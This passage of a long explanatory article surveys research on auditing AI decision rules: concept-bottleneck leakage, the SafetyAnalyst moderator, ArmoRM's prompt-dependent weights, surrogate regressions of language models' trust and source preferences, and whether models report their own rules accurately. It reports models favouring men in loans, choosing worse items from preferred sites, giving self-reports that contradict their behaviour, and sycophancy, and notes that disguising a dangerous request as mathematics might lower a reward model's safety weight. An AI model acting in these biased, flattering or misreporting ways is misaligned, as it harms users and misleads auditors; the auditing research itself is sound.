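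In another test, the answer depended on whether at least two of three independent facts were true, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A model that knows only those two can be right at most 75% of the time, because they settle the answer only when they agree, which is half the time, and it must guess when they disagree. The bottleneck exceeded 90% by passing information about the third fact through the scores for the other two. For an auditor, this is worse than an incomplete formula that leaves 5,000 unexplained, because the missing factor is hidden inside the named parts and the total is still correct.

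Rounding every score to yes or no reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with 100 random, meaningless concepts. A network distinguished odd digits from even ones 92% of the time using the unrounded scores and 78% of the time using the rounded ones. Enough meaningless answers can together still identify an image, so a long list of concepts is itself a risk.

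### Remedies and what they cost

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) measured the damage on the same bird photographs by counting how often a model got all 112 concepts right at once and how often it got the species right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Unrounded scores, joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Unrounded scores, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
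| Yes-or-no concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no concepts, predicted one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model with λ = 0.01 identified the species most accurately but almost never described a bird without a mistake. Koh and colleagues reported an average error of only 3.1% per concept at this setting, which over 112 concepts is three or four mistakes per bird. When Havasi and colleagues replaced the unrounded concept scores with the true values, models trained jointly or in sequence still often got the species wrong, because the correction removed the leaked information they relied on.

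The last row of the table shows one of two proposed remedies. The network predicts the concepts one at a time and uses its earlier answers, so it can learn that an animal with fur does not have scales. This recovered nearly all the accuracy lost by using yes-or-no concepts. It also made each round of training about seven times slower on a second task, which used hospital records.

Their other remedy, for lists that leave something out, is a separate channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns for itself. In the lender's case, this would be like adding an open line for "other reasons", which is better for an auditor than having those reasons hidden in the integrity score. Designers can also make the model decide without the extra channel. To measure what a list leaves out, they defined a completeness score, which is the information the named concepts carry about the answer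 divided by the information that the named concepts and the input together carry about it. A score of 1 means that the list omits nothing relevant in the input. Koh and colleagues had worried that such a channel would spoil corrections, but in these tests corrections worked as well as before, except on the birds when the model had only one or two groups of named concepts.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a less demanding fix. It runs the first network many times with random parts switched off, rounds the concepts each time, and averages the results, which preserves some information about the network's uncertainty. On data where the concepts had nothing to do with the answer, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. These remedies all limit what information passes through a concept, but they do not ensure that the network detects the concept from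 the right evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept scores back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it.

More recent work has not settled the matter. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses information theory to measure how much information leaks. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the standard design, in which each concept has its own part of the network's internal representation and training rewards that part for predicting the concept. This reward does not stop the part from holding other information too. Some newer designs replace each score with a longer list of numbers, which lets through information that the concepts do not capture, as *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based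 Models* (2026) disputes that designers should try to eliminate all leakage. That position is reasonable if accuracy matters most and the list of concepts is short, but it is much harder to defend for a lender, because the leaked information may be the applicant's age.

### SafetyAnalyst: a visible sum of harms and benefits

A language model can write its intermediate steps in words. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, used this to build a moderator, a program that decides whether an assistant should go along with a user's request. The moderator first lists everyone whom a helpful answer might affect. For each of them it lists actions that could do harm or good, and the effects of each action. It labels every effect by likelihood (low, medium or high), by extent (four levels), and as immediate or delayed. A separate formula then adds up all the effects:

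harmfulness = sum of (kind of action × likelihood × extent × immediacy)

Each factor is a weight between 0 and 1. Benefits enter the formula as negative values, with a discount. The formula has 28 adjustable numbers, including 16 for kinds of harmful action such as deception or privacy violations. Li and colleagues fitted the adjustable numbers to 500 requests, half harmful. Two small language models produce the lists, one for harms and one for benefits. They were trained on 18.5 million items that larger models had written about roughly 19,000 requests.

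The system reached an average F1 score of 0.81 on public tests, while the other moderators compared scored below 0.72. F1 combines the share of flagged requests that are harmful with the share of harmful requests that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. So the readable formula did not make this moderator less accurate than the others, although its large training set may explain much of its score.

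An auditor could object to several of the weights. Defamation has the highest weight of any kind of action, above harm to children. A benefit counts for 7.59% of a harm, so it takes about thirteen benefits to offset one comparable harm. Unlikely effects count for almost nothing, so a small chance of helping somebody commit mass murder would barely raise the score. A policy team could see this quickly and change one number. Defamation's top ranking may also be an accident of the 500 requests, just as an additive model's curves depend on how the algorithm fits them.

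The lists are harder to audit. The larger models named on average more than ten affected parties per request, with at least three actions for each party and three effects for each action, or at least 90 effects in total. The formula shows accurately how these become a score, but few people would check 90 entries. The formula also adds up every entry, so the score depends on how many the language model writes. A model that has detected a harmful request might list more victims or mark every effect as highly likely, which would raise the score without any particular entry being the reason. Coarse labels prevent information from leaking through decimal values, but it can still leak through the length of the list.

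### ArmoRM: named scores with changing weights

SafetyAnalyst applies the same weights to every request. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a system whose weights vary. ArmoRM is a reward model, which grades a language model's answers during training so that the language model learns to give better ones. It scores each answer on 19 named objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network, the gating network, weights each objective based on the user's prompt. The weights add up to 1, and the grade is the weighted sum of the scores. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights would be too rigid, since safety should count for more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer than when it asks for help with mathematics.

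ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model rates the better of two answers higher. The single-score model that Wang and colleagues built it from scored 83.6, and a model more than forty times its size scored 89.3.

For any one answer, an auditor can read the 19 scores and 19 weights and check the sum. Suppose only two objectives matter and an answer scores 0.2 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 its grade is 0.41, and with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 it is 0.83. The auditor can see which weights the gating network produced but not why, because that network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. With no general rule to inspect, the auditor can only test a sample of prompts. Whoever writes the prompt also influences the weights, so a dangerous request that looks like a mathematics exercise might lower the weight on safety. Designers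 could set a minimum weight for safety, which an auditor could verify without understanding the gating network.

Leakage may affect these scores too. Scores on most of the objectives rose with the length of the answer, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, chosen to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset. But uncorrelated scores can still share information. Mahinpei and colleagues had tested a method that removes correlations between concepts and found that they could still predict each concept from the numbers that represented the others. All 19 scores are also weighted sums of the same internal numbers, from a network that had earlier learned to give one overall grade, so an answer that is merely pleasing might score well on honesty.

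*reward-lens* (2026) examined how ArmoRM forms a preference between two answers, layer by layer. In a single-score model, half of the final difference in score appeared about 90% of the way through the network, regardless of which quality the pair tested. In ArmoRM, this point came earlier on average and varied much more between pairs, which the paper attributes to the changing weights. It seems that an auditor who has learned how ArmoRM handles one prompt can assume little about how it handles the next.

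### When several readable models vote

A cautious designer may have several models check the same request and vote. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied how hard it is to explain the combined decision. They count a model as interpretable if a computer can explain its decisions efficiently, whereas Lipton's definitions concern what a person can follow. One kind of explanation is the smallest set of inputs that determines the decision regardless of the other inputs. Another is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the decision.

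Suppose an agent refuses a request only when two scorecards both flag it. Both scorecards add up points for the same four yes-or-no facts about the request, worth 3, 5, 9 and 14 points. Scorecard A flags totals of 13 or more, and scorecard B flags totals of 13 or less. Both flag a request only when its total is exactly 13, which no combination of these four numbers produces. The agent therefore never refuses a request, although each scorecard is easy to understand and seems strict.

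A person can check all 16 combinations of four facts, but 60 facts have more than a billion billion combinations. Whether the agent can ever refuse is trivial to determine for either scorecard alone. For the two together, it depends on whether some of the 60 numbers add up to an exact target. This is the subset-sum problem. No known method solves it quickly in every case, and none exists if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Bassan and colleagues use this construction to prove that two linear models are enough to make explanations hard to compute.

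If a system combines many models, making each one smaller does not make the system easier to explain. Using fewer models does help when they are decision trees, because the work grows roughly as the number of endpoints per tree raised to the power of the number of trees. A tree nine questions deep has up to 512 endpoints, so two such trees give up to about 262,000 combinations. Rotterdam's welfare model had 500 trees of up to that depth, and the corresponding number has more than 1,300 digits. A single neural network is already hard to explain in this sense, and combining several by vote does not move the problem into a harder complexity class.

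These results concern exact explanations in the worst case, and real systems are often easier to explain. If the points are small whole numbers, as on most scorecards, a standard method solves the two-scorecard puzzle quickly even for 60 facts. The difficulty also comes from the voting, because an agent that added the two scorecards' totals and compared the sum with one threshold would be using a single linear model.

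Someone who certified the two scorecards separately could describe each correctly and still approve an agent that refuses nothing. The certifier has to test the assembled system for the property that matters, such as refusing every request for passwords, and repeat the test after any change. Suppose the designers move both limits to 17, the sum of both 3 + 14 and 3 + 5 + 9, so that the agent refuses some requests. If a later update makes scorecard B object only to totals of 16 or less, the scorecards no longer object to any of the same totals, and the agent again accepts everything.

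## Inferring a language model's trust rule from its choices

SafetyAnalyst and ArmoRM have named parts because their designers built them in. A bank that asks a general-purpose language model how much to lend gets only a figure, but it can find out by experiment what affects that figure. It can write hundreds of applications that differ only in a few traits, such as the applicant's track record or age, send them to the model, and calculate how much each difference changes the offer. The result looks like the invented lender's formula, with a weight for each trait, although nobody programmed a formula into the model.

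### From choices to weights

Psychologists have long described human judges in this way. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies to language models an approach that goes back to Brunswik's lens model of 1952, which treats a judgment as a weighted sum of the cues the judge can observe:

judgment = constant + weight₁ × cue₁ + weight₂ × cue₂ + …

A regression finds the weights, or coefficients, that best fit this formula to the judge's recorded decisions. The weights are useful only if the cues vary independently, which age and experience rarely do in a bank's old files. In a conjoint experiment, the researcher writes the cases and can combine every age with every length of experience. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) uses this method, which comes from political science, to study how language models judge economic policies.

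If one of the cues is a price, an auditor can convert the weights into money. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), models chose between hotel rooms. Dividing the weight on a harbour view by the weight on price gives the number of Hong Kong dollars a model would pay for the view. Every model preferred the desirable features and disliked higher prices, so someone glancing at the weights would have seen nothing wrong. But Gemini 3.1 Pro valued the features about two times as much as people do, GPT-4o about three times and Llama 70B about four times, so a user whose agent booked rooms this way would overpay.

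A formula obtained in this way is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to another system's inputs and outputs. Like ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS, it may predict the outputs well and still describe a different computation. A language model turns an application into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers, and it need not compute a competence score or multiply one by a weight along the way. Many different computations would lead to the same choices, so researchers cannot tell from the choices alone which one the model performs, however many they collect. They have to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

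### Five models, five scenarios and a thousand people

In a 2026 study in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*, Lerman and Dover used regression to work out how language models trust people. They gave five models five situations: lending money to a small business owner, donating to the founder of a nonprofit, trusting a babysitter, rating a boss, and relying on a trip instructor. They varied how competent, benevolent and honest the person seemed, and the person's age, gender and religion. They ran 43,200 simulations and gave about 1,000 people the same kinds of decisions.

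Each model first gave its trust figure, such as the size of the loan, and then rated the person's competence, benevolence and integrity in the same chat. The regressions predicted the trust figure from these ratings. In the trip instructor scenario, the weights for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 9.20 for competence, 4.22 for benevolence and 4.62 for integrity. An extra point of competence therefore went with slightly more trust than an extra point each of benevolence and integrity combined (8.84). That weighting seems reasonable for someone responsible for a group's safety.

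Competence, benevolence and integrity generally raised the trust that both people and models placed in someone. The main difference was that people who thought someone competent also tended to think them kind and honest, while the models' ratings of the three traits were less strongly correlated. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026), the press release for the study, describes the models as scoring the traits "almost like separate columns in a spreadsheet". The models also differed from one another, and in some cases one rewarded a trait that another penalised. An auditor therefore can't assume that weights fitted to one model apply to another.

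### Whether the formula is easy to audit

The evidence doesn't support the idea that a model's trust rule is easy to audit if the model keeps its judgments in separate columns. If it were, an auditor could read the three weights, object to any that look wrong, and ask the developer to change them.

The formula leaves much of the variation in the trust figures unexplained. Adjusted R² measures the share of that variation that a regression accounts for, corrected for the number of terms. For GPT-5 and the trip instructor it was 0.366, so the formula didn't account for nearly two thirds of the variation. Across the models and scenarios it ranged from 0.063, where the formula describes almost nothing about how the model decides, to 0.838.

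Some of the remaining variation may be chance, but the R² of 0.366 doesn't show how much. An auditor could measure this by sending GPT-5 the same description of an instructor fifty times. If the answers varied about as much as the formula leaves unexplained, the formula would have missed nothing systematic, and no formula could achieve a higher R². If the answers were nearly the same, most of the decision would depend on something in the descriptions that the formula omits.

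The order of the questions causes a different problem, because the model could see the trust figure it had just given when it rated the person's traits. If it had offered a large loan, it might then have given a high integrity rating to be consistent. The loan would have influenced the rating, but the regression would still have shown a positive weight on integrity. The hotel experiment avoids this because its regressions use the features that the researchers put into the descriptions, not the model's ratings of them. The weak correlation between the ratings is also less informative than it looks. A model can rate a skilled but dishonest instructor high on skill and low on honesty just by reporting the description correctly, whether or not it kept the two traits separate when it decided how far to trust him.

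The formula is also a sum only because the researchers chose to fit a sum. Suppose a model gives a trustee 100 points if the trustee has both competence and integrity, and 0 otherwise. If an auditor tests all four combinations equally often and fits a weighted sum, the best fit is −25 + 50 × competence + 50 × integrity.

| Competent | Honest | Model's trust | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
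| No | No | 0 | −25 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 25 |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 75 |

The formula has an R² of 0.67, much higher than the one for GPT-5 and the trip instructor. Yet the auditor would conclude that integrity adds 50 points for everybody, when it adds 100 for a competent person and nothing for an incompetent one. The example is plausible, because Mayer and colleagues held that a lack of any one property can undermine trust. Adding a term for competence multiplied by integrity would fix the formula in this case. But six traits have 15 such pairs, and a formula that includes them all is much harder to read.

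Researchers who study human judgment ran into the same difficulty. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a finding by Brehmer and colleagues that linear models fit people's judgments well even when those judgments are partly non-linear, so a good fit is weak evidence that a judge is adding up separate factors.

A more flexible surrogate can come much closer to the system it describes. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried 32 medical prediction models without looking inside them and wrote a surrogate for each. Its surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's. But they typically had 128 terms, including about 25 products of two inputs, while the analyst's had 42. The fit was worst for neural networks, at 0.923, even though their inputs already had names.

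Two surrogates can also predict a model's choices equally well but differ on which attributes drove them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares an additive formula with other surrogates of the same model, including a lookup table that stores the model's usual choice for each combination of attributes. The main results changed little across surrogates, but the lookup table agreed less often with the formula about which attribute had driven a decision. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether researchers can use open language models to explain closed ones, similarly reports that two models can make the same predictions while relying on different parts of the input.

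*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that a surrogate could match a neural network closely and still lose whatever made the network more accurate than simple models. This matters for safety audits because a dangerous rule may apply only rarely. If a coding agent obeyed anyone who claimed to be the system administrator, and such a claim came up once in a thousand tests, omitting that rule would hardly lower the surrogate's R².

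### What the weights revealed about age and gender

The method did find differences in treatment that an auditor could act on. In the loan scenario, all five models offered men more than women. The difference ranged from $1,912 to $7,684 and averaged about $5,000, as much as the unexplained gap in the invented lender's offers. Among the human participants, the applicant's gender had no statistically significant effect. In the models, age had larger effects than gender. The models often favoured older people but sometimes favoured younger ones. Religion also affected their decisions, especially those about money.

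This result is more reliable than the trait weights because Lerman and Dover set each applicant's gender, so the model could not have changed it to fit the loan. The result also doesn't depend much on the real rule being a sum. If a model gave the extra money only to older men, the weight on gender would be wrong for both age groups, but it would still be a reasonable average over the applications tested.

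Leakage could still make the figures understate the effect of gender. The regression includes the model's own ratings of the applicant, so any advantage men gain through higher competence ratings would be counted as an effect of competence. An auditor can check for this by leaving out the ratings and comparing the average offers to men and women whose applications were otherwise identical.

That comparison doesn't require a regression, and the journalists in Rotterdam did much the same by changing one input at a time. But a regression puts every effect in the same units, so a bank can see that being male is worth 5,000 dollars and compare this with the value of a better record. The bank can't set the weight to zero, as a doctor could with the asthma term, because the weight exists only in the surrogate. It would have to retrain the model, change its instructions or hide the applicant's gender,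 and then run the experiment again.

### The same article under different names

The trustee can also be a newspaper, a journal or a shop. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) tested whether twelve language models prefer some sources to others when the content is the same. They wrote pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attributed each story to a different outlet, and asked a model which one met higher journalistic standards. They repeated this for many pairs of outlets and in both orders. A model that judged only the content would choose each outlet about half the time. They did the same with research papers and products.

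Several models had strong preferences, and these models largely agreed on the ranking. Larger models generally had stronger preferences than smaller ones. Training after the initial stage also affected preferences, since two models built from the same base model had markedly different ones.

Many of the preferences depended on the subject, often sensibly. Models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health topics but only 19% on computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. This fits Mayer and colleagues' view that competence is specific to a domain. A simple surrogate with a single weight for the journal would average the two figures and be wrong about both subjects, so the formula needs a separate term for each combination of source and topic.

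Other preferences were harder to defend. One model chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on the social network X, apparently because it did not recognise the handle. A familiar-looking name can also make a model more likely to choose a source, so Khan and colleagues warn that an attacker could imitate a trusted brand. Some models also treated an outlet differently depending on whether its description gave its age or the equivalent founding year.

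The models were also asked directly which sources they preferred. Their answers matched their choices much better for some models and types of source than for others, and the stated preferences were usually more extreme. GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to sources with more followers when choosing. An auditor who relied on the model's own account would have got the direction of this effect wrong.

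Khan and colleagues tested how much the source matters when the content also differs, using real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects news articles from the political left, centre and right. A model saw three articles about an event and chose one. Showing the outlets' names changed the choices considerably. When the researchers swapped the names, many models still chose the left-leaning or centrist outlet, even though the article under its name now came from the right. Someone who only counted the chosen articles might conclude that the models prefer left-wing arguments, when much of the effect comes from the names.

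Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. More specific instructions worked better in a test with sellers on Amazon. When asked to put price first, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. When asked for fast delivery, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. It seems easier to get a model to prioritise a stated criterion than to ignore information it has already seen.

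A preference measured in one experiment may also fail to hold in another. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with sources that contradicted each other. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim reversed the preference. An auditor who showed each claim only once would have found the preference but missed how easily anyone could reverse it. Schuster's proposed correction reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

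### When the source outweighs the request

An agent that searches the web finds its own results instead of choosing between two versions of the same article. These results differ in quality, so the agent may often choose a site because it has better products, not because the agent prefers that source. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations for twelve search agents, using 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and academic papers. A language model that could not see where each result came from judged which of the user's requirements the result met. The researchers then compared results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements. They also showed the agent each list repeatedly, with every item appearing in every position, so that a site could not benefit from appearing first.

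From these comparisons they calculated a rating for each site. If sites A and B have ratings a and b, then the chances that the agent selects only A's item, selects only B's, or treats the two alike are in the proportions

e^a : e^b : ν × e^((a + b)/2)

where ν controls how common ties are. If a is 0.4, b is 0 and ν is 2, for example, the chances are about 30%, 20% and 50%. An average site has a rating of 0, so this gives A a preference score of 10 percentage points. The ratings are another surrogate, with one number for each site instead of one for each trait.

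All twelve agents preferred some sites and avoided others in each of the three domains. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided its competitor Expedia. All twelve preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Among the four most common sites in each domain, the median score was 15 points for a preferred site and −18 for an avoided one. Newer models in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences than older ones, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

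Song and colleagues then paired items where one met exactly one fewer requirement than the other. They counted the cases where the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the agent preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the agent selected the worse item 68% of the time in the median case. When the sites were the other way round, it did so 2% of the time. When the agent had no clear preference for or against either site, it did so 19% of the time. A user who asks for a hotel with parking could therefore get one without it because the hotel with parking was listed on a site the agent avoids.

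These percentages may not be due entirely to the site's name. Two items can meet the same requirements and still differ in ways the judge ignored, such as how clearly the page describes them. To isolate the name's effect, the researchers changed only the displayed source. Every agent in every domain was more likely to select an item when it carried a preferred site's name. The difference ranged from 19 percentage points (GPT-5.4-nano) to 65 (Llama 4 Maverick) for shopping, and from 2.5 to 24 for accommodation. Hiding the source weakened the preferences, and most of that effect came from hiding the web address.

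Ordinary training can produce such a preference unintentionally. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three models on 5,000 examples to choose the product that better met a request. One shop in each pair offered the better product in 80% of the examples. After training, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. The training examples had rewarded only the better product, so an auditor checking each example would have found no mistake. The preference came from how often that shop offered the better product. Training on a balanced set of examples also reduced the models' existing preference for Amazon from between 54% and 63% to about 50%.

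Missing information made the agents rely more on the source. When a request specified a price and the results didn't give one, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by saying that it was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with the price had almost no effect, like the failed instruction in the AllSides experiment. Telling them that the shop they avoided was usually cheap lowered the preference by 7 to 23 points. To write that instruction, an engineer needs to know which shop the agent avoids, and the fitted ratings show this. But the instruction only replaces one unsupported assumption about prices with another, which will be false for some products.

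## Asking a language model to report its own rule

Asking a model what it relies on takes one question, while fitting weights or ratings to its choices takes hundreds or thousands of test cases. The model's answer is a self-report, its own statement of what drives its decisions, and it can be convincing even when it is false. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, described the opposite of its actual preference among news sources.

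To check a model's self-report, researchers need another source for its rule. They can train a rule into the model or estimate one from its choices. Then they ask the model for its rule in a fresh conversation, where it can't infer the rule from choices it has just made, and compare its answer with the trained or estimated rule.

### Training in a preference and asking for it

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 invented shoppers, each facing a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a condo and Thor a refrigerator. Each shopper's options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for the condos, and the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The shopper always chose the option with the higher weighted total.

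The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each character. These 5,000 examples did not include the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, with every choice in a separate conversation. The researchers estimated the weights behind these new choices with a logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum to yes-or-no decisions. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so both models had largely learned the rules.

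Finally, the researchers told each model to imagine choosing as the character and to state only how heavily it weighted each attribute. They asked ten times per character, each time in a new conversation, and averaged the answers. The stated weights correlated with the recovered ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Squaring 0.54 gives about 0.29, so a straight-line fit to GPT-4o's stated weights accounts for about 29% of the variation in its recovered weights. Some of the remaining variation may come from error in the regression, which used only 50 choices in each setting.

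The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. Before the extra training, the models stated weights that had correlations of just 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights they used after it.

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report their own weights. They gave the models the correct weights for half the characters, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o mini, or about 55% of the variation. They cite 0.80 as the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights.

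The third experiment used preferences that the models had not been trained to have. They made choices for 100 new characters, such as a cereal for Jean Valjean, and had to rely on what they already assumed about each character. Training the models to report their preferences raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This experiment is closer to a bank's situation, because nobody chose the weights in the bank's model. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense could have produced both the choices and the reports, and a bank might get an equally good answer by asking a different model.

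A high correlation between reported and true weights can hide the error that matters most to an auditor. Suppose a lending model's true weights are 100 for track record, 60 for references, 20 for collateral, −40 for age and −80 for debt. It reports weights of 90, 70, 30, 40 and −90. The correlation is 0.87, higher than any in these experiments, but the reported weight for age has the wrong sign. It indicates that the model favours older applicants when it penalises them.

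### Following a rule without being able to state it

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose as the characters would, but only the largest showed signs of reporting their preferences accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the preferences backwards (their reports were negatively correlated with their choices), and nobody has explained why.

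Surprisingly, the reports also took longer to become accurate than the choices did. In a tuned version of the largest model, after 1,000 training steps, the weights behind the choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, while the reports matched the choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. An auditor who tested only the choices would have seen a modest improvement and missed the change from a nearly useless report to a good one. The delay may be particular to Qwen3. When Atkinson and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's Gemma 4, only the larger one reported well, and its reports didn't lag behind its choices in this way.

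The researchers suggest that a model may be able to describe a preference only if the preference is available before the layers that put things into words. When they removed the trained changes a few layers at a time, the version that reported its preference accurately depended on layers five or six places earlier than the inaccurate version did. In a further test, Qwen3-14B reported badly after ordinary training but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

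This suggested a way to judge a report without reading it. For each of 32 new characters, Atkinson and colleagues trained one model that reported accurately and one that did not, and measured how far the same trained weights drove both the choice and the report. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The models that reported accurately averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. But the two groups overlapped, so a bank could learn very little from a particular model's low score.

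An accurate report also doesn't prove that the model produced it through introspection. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on Macbeth's choices may have given the model a stored description of Macbeth's tastes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, cast similar doubt on experiments in which models detect that someone has tampered with their activations. They added trials that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, and four open models often reported tampering in those trials too. The models seem to have detected something unusual without identifying what it was. An auditor can use an accurate description whatever its source, but a stored description could become wrong if an update changes the rule and not the description.

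### Naming what decided an answer

Someone who contests a single decision may need to know only which factor settled it. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* tests whether models can name that factor. Models from four families chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and said which attribute mattered most. A formula fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted 80% of its new ones. The attribute the model named was the one that contributed most in the formula only 61% of the time, compared with about 25% for naming one at random. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the formula, which only approximates how the model chooses. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so their answers were not arbitrary.

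For trust computations, it is more useful to ask which outside information an answer relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven leading models on this. Each model received a question with an answer suggested by the user, and had to end its response with a line naming anything it had relied on. The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once without it, and as not influential if the model had rejected it or gave the same answer at least three times without it.

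Nine of the eleven models each named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71% of them, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. To penalise both mistakes, Zhou and colleagues averaged the share of influential suggestions that a model named and the share of the others that it correctly left out. A model that always answers "none" or always names the user would score 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

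Training helped a lot. The researchers corrected the last line of open models' own responses to match the result of the reruns, then trained the models on the corrected responses. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the four trained models scored between 0.85 and 0.90. But the training has to cover the right kinds of source. When Qwen3-8B learned only from users' suggestions, its score for results returned by software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name the user or nobody. Broader training still barely improved its reports about notes in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the same corrected labels could teach a model to conceal an influence.

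### Stated trust between models

Companies increasingly have language models work together, and might ask one model how much it trusts another before letting them share a task. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model's answer predicts its behaviour. For each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, they paired two copies of the model, one as trustor and the other as trustee.

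They tried to build trust through three rounds of friendly conversation, which either the models generated or the researchers scripted. They also gave the trustor instructions that described an existing relationship, with and without the conversation. In all there were about two dozen variants. After each, they measured trust in one of three ways:

- The trustor answered an 18-question scale that psychologists use for close relationships, with questions about whether the partner is dependable and predictable and whether one can have faith in them.
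- It decided how much money to hand over in 36 investment games, where the trustee might return a share of the profit. The budgets went from the usual $10 up to $100,000.
- It faced an argument against its own view, on 434 contentious yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons of politicians. The argument on each question was the same in every variant.

A little small talk made GPT-4o report much more trust in its partner but hardly changed DeepSeek-V3's answers. In the games, only Gemini clearly invested more, and DeepSeek-V3 invested less when the stakes were high. All the methods of building trust made the models easier to persuade. Since the arguments were identical, the difference must have come from the conversation or the instructions.

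Buyl and colleagues compared how the variants ranked on each measure. The rankings were similar across the two persuasion tests, and also across the parts of the questionnaire. Correlations between different kinds of measure ranged from weak to strongly negative, so a variant that greatly increased stated trust could do little for persuasion, or the reverse. They suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell others what they want to hear. The trustee itself asked the questions, such as whether the trustor had found it dependable, and the trustor risked nothing by giving a flattering answer.

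The questionnaire may also be the wrong instrument. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has shown that human questionnaires measure anything in language models. It also found that training after the initial stage made models describe themselves more warmly in 62 of the 67 before-and-after pairs compared.

The result from Buyl and colleagues comes from older models and a few closely related variants, and it doesn't show that a model which states high trust in a given conversation will be hard to persuade. It still gives a company a reason to test persuasion directly, because an agent could give the same questionnaire answers as before and yet have become easier to mislead.

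### Stated confidence

A model can also report how much others should rely on it by stating its confidence in an answer. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared these statements with the information in the model's activations. They studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and sampled 50 answers to each question to measure how often a model answered correctly.

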